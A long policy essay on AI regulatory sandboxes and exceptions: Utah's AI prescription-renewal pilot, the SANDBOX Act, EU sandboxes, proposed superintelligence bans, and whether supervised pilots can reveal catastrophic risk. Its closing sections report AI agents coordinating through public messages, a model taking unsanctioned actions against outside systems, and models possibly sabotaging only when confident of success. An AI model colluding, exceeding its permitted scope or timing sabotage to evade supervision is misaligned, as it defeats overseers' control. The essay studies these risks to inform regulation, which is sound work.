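To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, any new symptoms or side effects, and what else they take. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must refer complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. It may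 not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, so it cannot renew the stimulants and opioids that made DEA's telemedicine exception contentious. The original list had about 190 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners.

The pilot is also a staged permit, with three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
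2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterward.
3. From then on, doctors review a sample of 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The office has since tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only with the office's approval. This presumably stops a company from qualifying with vitamin D prescriptions and then renewing blood thinners before a doctor has reviewed any of those renewals. The office also removed two drugs from the list, a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital and the heart drug flecainide.

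250 renewals without a serious error would still be consistent with a true error rate of 1.2 percent, or one in 83, by the rule of three. Because most mistakes with these drugs will not do serious harm within days, that record would be a reasonable basis for moving doctors' review from before the prescription to shortly after it, but not for ending the review.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score for moving on. The office has been stricter with newer pilots in which an AI also diagnoses patients, such as Nolla Health's treatment of mild acne. In Nolla's pilot, two doctors must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to advance only after the AI and the doctors have agreed in at least 95 percent of cases and the AI has handled hundreds of cases without missing a condition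 that should have stopped it. These stricter terms suggest that the office has learned from experience, though only about how to run a pilot.

### The first results

Every month, Doctronic must tell the office how many renewals its AI approved and refused and how often doctors agreed with the AI. It must also pass on complaints and any harm to patients that it becomes aware of. The requirement to report harm is weak because a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic.

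According to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report on the pilot, the office had received two monthly reports about three months after the launch and had not been told of any serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found vulnerabilities, but the office thought these vulnerabilities were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

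The absence of incidents is weak evidence about the AI, because doctors were still checking every renewal. Their disagreements with it are more informative. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results for the first five months, which appeared in May 2026.

| AI's decision | Share of requests | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
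| Renew | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91% of cases; the first or a second doctor agreed in 97% |
| Refer to a doctor | 28% | Doctors agreed in 69% of cases and found the AI too cautious in 31% |

The review process behind the 97 percent figure favored the AI. A second doctor looked at a case only if the first had not approved the renewal and wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved. Even at 97 percent, about three of every hundred renewals the AI recommended satisfied neither doctor. In the third phase, most such renewals would go out unexamined.

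Those cases may not have been dangerous. Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analyzed by April as minor to moderate risks at worst, and officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The office has rightly begun an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it too cautious. That would make the service more useful, but the doctors would have reviewed an older version, just as Waymo drove its early miles with older software. The agreement does not require Doctronic to restart the 250-patient count when it changes the software.

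A more basic problem is that the pilot has no control group. It measures whether doctors agree with the AI, but the case for changing the law depends on whether patients do worse with the AI than with ordinary renewals. Doctronic wrote in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, a system that asks about side effects every time might be safer than current practice, even if it makes some mistakes. The office could test this by randomly assigning patients who request renewals to the AI or to an ordinary doctor's office, then comparing their health some months later.

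### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagrees about what ordinary renewals involve. It wrote in April 2026 that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who skip this may spend years on an outdated treatment. The board, which learned of the pilot only after it was live, recommended suspending it immediately.

The state declined the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that doctors still reviewed every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board had only an advisory role. The department also denied promoting any private company, which is harder to accept because it had issued *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* in January.

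The answer about safety was sound for the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later ones. The American College of Physicians made this point more precisely in June when it objected to letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. It argued that a refill request may be when someone notices that a patient is getting worse. The pilot can test part of this claim by counting how often doctors in the first phase catch problems the AI missed, but it can't show what a patient's own doctor would have noticed, because the reviewing doctors see only what the AI collected.

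The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses a related problem, whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records. The slides for the medical board list better access to records as one of the improvements to the pilot. A working group from the board now discusses new proposals with the office before approval. The complaint therefore improved the process, though asking the board first would have been easier.

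Liability also remains uncertain. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not worked out whether the company behind the AI would bear a doctor's usual responsibility. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, so an injured patient would at least be able to sue a party that could pay damages.

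### Whether any agreement has led to a statute

I found no Utah statute that clearly resulted from what an agreement showed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists five laws it has supported, including the one that created the office. The closest candidate is a 2025 law that limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. ElizaChat had an agreement in the same field, but it is unlikely to have produced much data in time. The law seems to have come from the office's other research. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour and focus groups, and the office was already working on legislative language by then.

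In 2026 the Utah Legislature amended the sandbox act, which now allows two extensions. Doctronic's agreement allowed only one. The exceptions can therefore last longer, but the rule that a clinician must authorize prescriptions has not changed.

Officials' slides list four long-term arrangements that might replace the pilots: AI working under a doctor's supervision, a license for AI modeled on a doctor's training and residency, approval through clinical trials, and oversight of each system throughout its life. Any of these could replace the individual agreements with a general rule. Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026, and under the act the office had to make a new decision for the pilot to continue.

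### The SANDBOX Act

The federal proposal has a much clearer route to repeal. Senator Ted Cruz introduced U.S. Congress' *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025) in September 2025, and Congress has not enacted it. The bill would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge of waivers for AI products. A company could ask to test a product, or offer it to consumers, without complying with particular federal rules. The waivers could cover agency rules and guidance, including rules that a statute orders an agency to write, but not statutes themselves.

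A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The director of the White House office would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem. The company would not need to show that anyone had learned anything from the waiver. The program would end after 12 years, so companies that joined late would presumably get less than ten.

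An agency would have 90 days to decide whether to waive its rules, and could extend that once by 30 days. If it did not answer, the director would presume that it did not object and could "proceed with the application". This is slightly weaker than deemed approval, because the director could still decline, and no waiver would take effect until the company had signed a written agreement with both the director and the agency head. The bill does not specify what happens if the agency head refuses to sign.

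If an agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve it if satisfied that the company had answered the agency's concerns. The director could also propose waivers, and the bill appears to let the director overrule an agency that refused one, so the same official could both propose and approve a waiver. Any company could then apply to use it, which would spread the advantage more widely than a waiver for one firm. Concentrating these decisions in the White House still seems unwise, because companies that donated to the president's party appear to have done better in seeking exclusions from the China tariffs.

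Cruz argues that many rules predate modern AI and block useful products for no good reason, and that companies in a sandbox would still have to follow other laws. The bill's text supports him in several respects. Consumers could still sue for damages, and companies would have to tell customers that the product was a test and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. If the agency refused a request, it would have to give reasons and explain why it could not approve part of the request, which is more than the FCA gives rejected applicants.

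Consumer advocates such as Public Citizen objected that the bill would let companies experiment on the public. Parts of the text support this objection. Utah can end an agreement for any reason, but under the bill the director could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its written agreement and did not fix the problem after at least 30 days. The bill gives no express power to revoke a waiver because a product proved dangerous while the company was following the terms. It also defines economic risk as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. An AI adviser that lost someone's savings might fall outside that definition, although it could still count as a deceptive practice.

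Companies would report less often than in Utah. Each would report three times in the first two years, and the only report the bill clearly requires during a renewal is one shortly before the renewal ends. The director would report to Congress every year on the number of applications and approvals, the companies and rules involved, the consumers affected, and any benefits or harm.

Each May the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. A resolution approving the list would get a fast track. Committees would lose control of it after ten legislative days, the House would debate it for two hours, and senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up. The bill sets no limit on Senate debate over the resolution itself, so opponents might still be able to block it there. If the resolution became law, the change would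 apply to everyone. No other scheme in these cases has such a direct procedure for this kind of conversion.

But the procedure favors repeal regardless of the evidence. The director must explain why each waived rule should be amended or repealed, and must do the same for rules that agencies refused to waive. The bill does not require the director to explain why a rule should stay. The director may also recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", even if no company has ever tested a product without that rule.

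Congress has also argued over AI Innovation Labs in the CLARITY Act, legislation mainly about cryptocurrency markets. An earlier bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, called for a lab at each federal financial regulator. A bank or other regulated firm could propose an "alternative compliance strategy", its own way of serving the purpose of a rule while it tested an AI product. Supporters think this would help firms that avoid useful AI because they can't predict how examiners will treat it. Critics worry that firms would escape consumer protections. Compared with the SANDBOX Act, these labs would leave decisions with the regulators who know the rules, but they would benefit existing financial firms more than outsiders.

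### The European sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The deadline was August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the Council and the European Parliament agreed to move it to August 2, 2027. In a sandbox, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan can include tests in real-world conditions.

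The company's main legal benefit is protection from fines. If it follows the plan and accepts the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for infringing the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision. The company remains liable for damage to third parties, and the authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

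When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. Regulators must take the report positively into account when they later check whether the product complies, which may speed up approval. The report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. National authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, with lessons and, where relevant, suggestions for revising the act.

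The disagreement between Ahern and Buscemi's group over whether these sandboxes can relax rules comes partly from the wording of Article 57, which tells authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, but within the limits of the law. I think Ahern has the better reading. A company that breaks a rule can escape the fine and still have to stop, so protection from a fine is different from permission. This distinction may matter little to the company during a test, but it matters more to the regulator, because a company that is trying to comply with a rule throughout the test provides little evidence about what would happen without it. The clearest relaxation is in Article 59, which lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes to develop certain AI systems in the public interest.

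Article 5 of the act prohibits practices including social scoring and, with some exceptions, the use of software to infer employees' emotions at work. Article 57 does not empower an authority to suspend these prohibitions. An authority could hardly agree to a plan that required a prohibited practice, though a lawyer might argue that the protection from fines covers every infringement of the act, including infringements of Article 5. Article 60 expressly keeps the prohibitions in force for real-world tests outside the sandboxes.

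The European Commission must consider every year whether to amend the list of prohibitions. It will have no sandbox evidence about uses such as emotion recognition in offices, because no company may try it on real employees. The same problem affects the American reviews of the ban on funding dangerous pathogen research.

### What each scheme could teach a regulator

| | Utah | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | EU AI Act |
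|---|---|---|---|
| What it can relax | State laws and rules | Federal agency rules | Mainly fines, and some limits on reusing data |
| Longest exception | 3 years | 10 years | A limited time set in the plan |
| If the regulator stays silent | No agreement | Director may proceed after 90 days | No agreed plan |
| Reporting | Monthly by the company | Three reports in the first two years | Exit report by the authority |
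| Route to a general rule | Yearly recommendations to legislators | Yearly repeal list with fast-track votes | Yearly suggestions for revising the act |

Utah's sandbox is the best suited to learning. Its agreements relax a specific rule, and the reviews by doctors produce evidence about the task that the rule restricts. Informing regulation is one of the program's statutory purposes, while the SANDBOX Act's purpose clause mentions only AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. But Utah's legislators can ignore the findings indefinitely without holding a vote. The SANDBOX Act would give Congress a quick way to act on evidence but would do little to ensure that the evidence was good. A better scheme would combine Utah's monthly data with the federal bill's procedure, and require reasons for keeping a rule as well as for repealing it.

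The European sandboxes are more likely to improve guidance than to show that a rule is unnecessary. Spain started a pilot with 12 high-risk AI systems before the deadline, and its AI supervisory agency later published guides to complying with the act.

All three schemes deal with the use of AI products, and none was designed to lift a ban on developing general AI. But the SANDBOX Act could interfere with such a ban if Congress imposed it by ordering an agency to write the detailed prohibition. The bill covers rules that a statute requires, so the White House might be able to waive the prohibition for a developer for up to ten years, unless Congress excluded it.

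Ending an exception would also be harder under a ban on general AI. Doctronic needed no permission to build its system. If Utah ends the agreement, the software will still exist, but doctors will go back to authorizing the renewals. A developer that lost its exception to a ban on general AI would still have the system that the ban was meant to prevent. None of the three schemes has rules for what should happen to such a system.

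## Exceptions in bans on advanced AI, proposed and imposed

Under a bill to ban superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any dangerous system that its developer may no longer keep, according to their outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). People who draft bans on advanced AI have thought hard about how to stop a developer, and some have written exceptions, but they have written much less about what evidence should end the ban.

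### Computing limits in a draft treaty

The most detailed exceptions are in a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would forbid countries from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test a system that does not exist yet, so the treaty limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI system.

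The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. Training a large model takes so many that developers count them in powers of ten.

| Operations used in training | What a developer could do |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Train without telling anyone |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Train after a report to an international agency, which can refuse or pause the run |
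| Above 10^24 | Train only under a carve-out |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross even the lower limit by accident. But the upper limit is low by industry standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, because many are freely available and nobody could withdraw them, but developers could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further.

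The drafters describe these numbers as guesses. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Officials deciding whether to grant an exception would have the same difficulty. They could read the developer's code and ask what the model was for, but they would have to approve the training run before anyone knew what the model could do.

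For a run in the middle band, the developer's government must give the agency all the training code, an estimate of the computing involved and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. However, the agency can extend this period as many times as it likes by giving notice, whereas the SANDBOX Act would allow only one extension. Unless a government successfully appeals against excessive delay, the agency can keep postponing its decision this way.

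According to the drafters' commentary, runs in the middle band require reporting but not approval. But the treaty's wording lets the agency deny a run if it gets too little access to the data. Negotiators would have to resolve this conflict, since it determines whether the agency registers runs or licenses them.

Once a training run has started, the agency can demand copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. It can also pause a whole class of runs. This is a sensible approach because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, but it works only if tests reveal the danger before training ends.

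### Who could vote for a carve-out

The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each have a seat, and the treaty's member countries would elect the other ten for two-year terms. By a two-thirds vote, the council could authorize carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out could permit supervised training above 10^24 operations, or create a presumption of approval in the middle band. The Director-General would also have to judge the activity safe, though it is unclear whether this requirement applies to the activities the treaty names or only to others.

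Two-thirds of 15 is ten, so the ten elected members could approve a carve-out even if all five permanent members voted against it. It is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government accepting that for a technology it considers a threat to its survival.

Changing the limits would be easier than granting an exception to them. The agency's technical staff can propose a new limit, and the council can adopt it by a simple majority of the members present and voting. That means eight votes with everyone present, or six with the minimum attendance of ten. An exception for a single cancer project would therefore need more support than raising the computing limit tenfold for every developer in the world.

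This arrangement has some merit, because a general limit treats all developers alike. Officials would have less chance to favor a friend, and Knight and Mitchell's objection to selective relief would not apply. But raising the limit for everyone is far more dangerous than letting one supervised team exceed it, so a cautious drafter would presumably want the higher majority for raising the limit. The arrangement may be an oversight. The treaty's general voting rules require two-thirds only for appointing or recalling the Director-General, and a majority for everything else, which conflicts with the separate rule for carve-outs.

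Tightening can happen faster. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit immediately and alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If the council does nothing, it therefore ends up with the old limit, whether someone had proposed raising it or the Director-General had already lowered it.

The agency would also test models from the middle band to help it adjust the limits. Most waiver schemes fail to collect this kind of evidence about the rule itself. For example, if better algorithms made models trained with 10^23 operations much more capable, the agency would learn that its limit had become too high. It would learn less about whether a higher limit was safe, since all of these models would be below the existing one. Carve-outs for models above the limit could help, but a self-driving system trained on road scenes would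 reveal little about general AI.

The agency would keep information about declared runs secret unless it found a violation. Developers have a good reason to want their code kept secret, but this secrecy would mean that outsiders could not check for favoritism the way they did with the tariff exclusions.

### A version for two governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a related proposal in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes the same computing limits but a very different decision process. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would act by unanimous consent. Other countries could join the agreement but might never get a seat on the council.

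A training run in the middle band would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so it presumably could not proceed if either side failed to respond. A technical body could authorize specialized training for narrow safety or medical purposes, but either government could veto its decisions. This veto arrangement is more realistic than a council that could outvote both powers, but it would also let each government hold up the other's medical research for reasons unrelated to safety.

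The opposite danger is that the two governments might each approve exceptions for the other's companies while everyone else stayed under the ban. Knight and Mitchell's insiders would then be countries, and the firms they protected would have no competitors anywhere.

Under MIRI's proposal, the only lawful way out of the ban is for the governments on the council to agree to end it. The governments would hold a review conference every three years, and the council could amend the agreement by consensus. A country could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, but it would still not be free to build superintelligence. During the notice period, the others could act to make sure it did not keep the means to do so, and the agreement would later allow sanctions or, as a last resort, an attack on its facilities.

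MIRI hopes the agreement would allow time for research into the safe design of superhuman AI, but its summary includes no test for when that research would be good enough. MIRI suggests that the two governments start with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then share information, notify each other of large training runs, test ways of verifying limits and only then sign a binding agreement. It proposes no comparable steps for ending the agreement. A review conference could design them, although governments that had spent years enforcing the ban might find it easier to renew the existing terms every three years, as Britain has done with its e-scooter trials.

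### A permanent ban with a temporary pause

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Congress has not enacted it.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the permanent ban before introducing it. Their outline covered AI that would "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is close to a definition of general AI. On the day they announced it, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill as introduced does not cover a system merely for matching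 human performance. It covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

It would probably still fall under the pause, which applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the treaty's upper limit. By MIRI's count, developers had trained about 30 such models by 2025. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors' outline also requires a process for reviewing models. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's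 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

None of the conditions for ending the pause requires advanced AI to have become safer. That is defensible, because the pause is meant to give the government time to build a regulator, which would then examine each system. The result would be permanent case-by-case licensing, but the sponsors chose it deliberately.

"Fully staffed" is a strange condition, however, because a large department nearly always has vacancies. A company and the government could end up in court over whether the pause had ended. If Congress created the department but gave it too little money, the pause could last indefinitely. The DEA was about seven years late with its telemedicine registration, but patients barely noticed because a temporary exception remained in force. Under this bill, a similar delay would leave the prohibition in force. But an administration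 that disliked the pause could hire quickly, publish a few weak rules and declare the pause over.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a bill from March, has a stricter exit. It would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. That requirement makes the moratorium harder for a friendly official to lift, but it also makes it much more likely that a divided Congress would leave the moratorium in place by accident.

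### The six precursor traits

The bill also bans any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.

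Del Schlangen argued in the magazine Reason in November 2026 that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models. The best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on their list. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill covers any system that automates research, however much it speeds up the work.

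This criticism seems right about what the bill says, but whether it is an objection depends on what one thinks of today's models. The sponsors cite these abilities as reasons to act, and Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies make more advanced products if their own leaders admit they are losing control. Casar added that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill, but reports that it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

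The breadth of the list creates a problem for the bill's licensing system, because the ban on precursor traits would continue after the pause on advanced AI ended. A company could wait for the department to open, submit its plan, and find that its system could never qualify because it was good at AI research. Charters would go only to large models with none of the six traits, and it is not obvious that anyone knows how to build a very capable model that cannot deceive people or write software for training other models.

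Research on these traits would be difficult too, because a scientist studying why a model deceives its users would have to possess one that does, and the sponsors' outline mentions no exception for research. The outline does direct the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down, and somebody would have to hold the system during this work. The agency could learn a good deal from it, and it would make sense for the bill to say who may carry it out and for how long.

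Officials might relax the ban by interpreting it, as reviewers can under the 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens. The AI department could find that a model does not really "deceive", or accelerates research only moderately. Companies would have a strong reason to ask for such findings in writing, because violators could face up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. These findings would work like waivers, so the department should have to publish them as it would waivers.

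ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake that would sacrifice both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he too is excited about medical uses. A medical exception like the treaty's would answer part of ITIF's objection, but not as it applies to general models, which scientists also use for medicine. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously, wanted a more measured approach.

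In November, Casar suggested a shorter bill that would only stop AI from building better AI without limit. He said the restriction would last until "we have better control on the situation". This exit condition is more relevant than whether a department is staffed, but someone would have to decide when control was good enough.

### Who would certify a consensus

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, with signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition that governments should not lift before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. These conditions concern the danger and the people exposed to it, so they are better reasons to lift a ban than a date or a number of miles. But this statement, which is only a few lines long,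 also does not name anyone to decide whether they are met.

To check the scientific condition, a government could ask a national academy, set up an international panel or survey researchers. Each method requires deciding who counts as a scientist in the field. If most experts on advanced AI worked for companies that wanted the ban lifted, including them would bias the answer, but excluding them would remove many of the people who understand the systems best. The certifier would also need to know how much risk "safely" allows. Scientists who put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and at one in a million might both call a project safe, even though the difference matters a great deal when everyone is exposed.

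The Falmouth consensus on recombinant DNA offers some precedent, but the experts who reached it knew their laboratory bacterium well. Scientists under a ban on superintelligence would have to agree about a system that nobody had been allowed to build. They might reach a consensus through theory and experiments on weaker systems, but it would be easier to dispute.

Public support is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because poll results can change depending on whether the questions mention cures for cancer or human extinction. A legislature could vote, but its members might be deciding about jobs or competition with China. The residents' board that reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a more promising model because its members studied the question before answering it, but it represented only one city. If superintelligence could kill people everywhere,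 the consent of Americans would not be enough, and there is no accepted way to obtain everyone else's.

The two conditions are also minimum requirements, since the statement is a call not to lift the ban *before* they are met. A government could accept that both were met and still keep the ban. The statement does not mention supervised exceptions. A pilot for one careful developer would still be development, so it would presumably have to wait for consensus, even if its supporters hoped the pilot would help create that consensus.

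### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

In June 2026 the American government restricted advanced AI without a ban or written terms for lifting the restrictions. A presidential order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

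Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market will probably not treat the next request for early access as voluntary.

It is unclear from the dates alone what the 19 days achieved. Anthropic may have fixed a fault, officials may have tested the models and found less danger than they feared, or the two sides may have reached a bargain about something else. Only the first two would be useful evidence when deciding about another company's model. In early November, the government was still withholding information about how the testing framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026),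 so a company new to the process could not look up what it would have to show.

California's freeway order against Waymo is a useful comparison because it was also a quick decision about a product already on the market. The DMV named the hazard, so other manufacturers could learn what to avoid, and its regulations set out how a company can get a restriction lifted.

The government can justify keeping the details of a dangerous capability secret, since publishing a method for attacking computers would help attackers. Keeping the review procedure secret is harder to justify, because the government could announce which kinds of test it runs, how long a review may take and who makes the final decision without helping anyone misuse a model. The Commerce Department in particular has reason to disclose its procedure, given the unrecorded meetings in its steel and aluminum program.

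## Whether a supervised pilot of general AI could reveal catastrophic risk

If an authority lets one developer run a general AI system under supervision for a year and nothing goes wrong, the system is less likely to be dangerous than it seemed beforehand. How much less likely depends on whether a dangerous system would have shown signs of danger during that year.

Let *p* be the chance, before the pilot, that the system is dangerous, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe if the authority lifted the ban. Let *d* be the chance that a dangerous system shows this during the pilot and the supervisors notice. A clean pilot can come about in two ways. Either the system is dangerous and nobody finds out, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it is safe, which has probability 1 − *p*. After a clean pilot, the chance that the system is dangerous is therefore:

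*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10 percent and *d* is 0.9, a clean pilot lowers the chance of danger to about 1 percent. If *d* is 0.05, the chance is still about 9.5 percent, so the authority has learned almost nothing in a year. The 10 percent is only an illustration, so the table also shows results for other values of *p*.

| Chance of danger before the pilot | After a clean pilot, *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
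|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

An authority that starts at a probability of 10 percent and wants to get below one in a thousand needs a *d* of more than 99 percent. To get below one in a million, it needs a *d* of about 99.999 percent. The rule of three avoids this problem for driverless cars only by assuming that a car will crash as often after the test as during it.

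Running more pilots is of limited help. Ten independent pilots with a *d* of 0.05 each would lower a risk estimate of 10 percent to about 6 percent. But pilots are independent only if they would miss the danger for unrelated reasons. If a disaster requires a million copies of the system and every pilot runs a thousand, ten pilots reveal no more about that danger than one.

A pilot that goes badly is more informative. If *d* is 0.05 and a safe system has a 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 36 percent. An alarm in a weak pilot can therefore give an authority a fair reason to keep a ban, even though a clean result would give it hardly any reason to lift the ban.

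### Harm that needs more room than a pilot allows

A pilot limits the number of users, the number of copies and what the system can reach, and some harms depend on those things. A system with a thousand users cannot sway a national election or become something every bank needs, so a pilot of that size could not show whether the system would do either with a hundred million users.

Some behavior also appears only when several systems run at once. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Its *Incident Report* describes how one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and how later agents found and used what it had left behind. Supervisors who ran each agent in isolation could not have seen this.

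Longer tasks have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted, and staff saw failures that existing tests had missed.

A large pilot can also leave out the conditions that matter. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems, and at first found six runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs from the same mixture would have had about a 96 percent chance of including none of the six. Yet in a single AISI exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

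The circumstances mattered a lot. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Running the usual exercises more times would not have filled that gap.

A system that pursued its own goals might also wait to act until it was likely to succeed. In November 2025 UK AISI reported that three Anthropic models had not sabotaged safety research in its tests, but warned that sophisticated models might do so only when confident of success. Supervisors try to make sabotage unlikely to succeed, so with such a system, better supervision could make a pilot safer while also lowering *d*.

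### Testing one model and releasing another

Even a perfect pilot gives direct evidence only about the model it tested, and developers replace their models every few months. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

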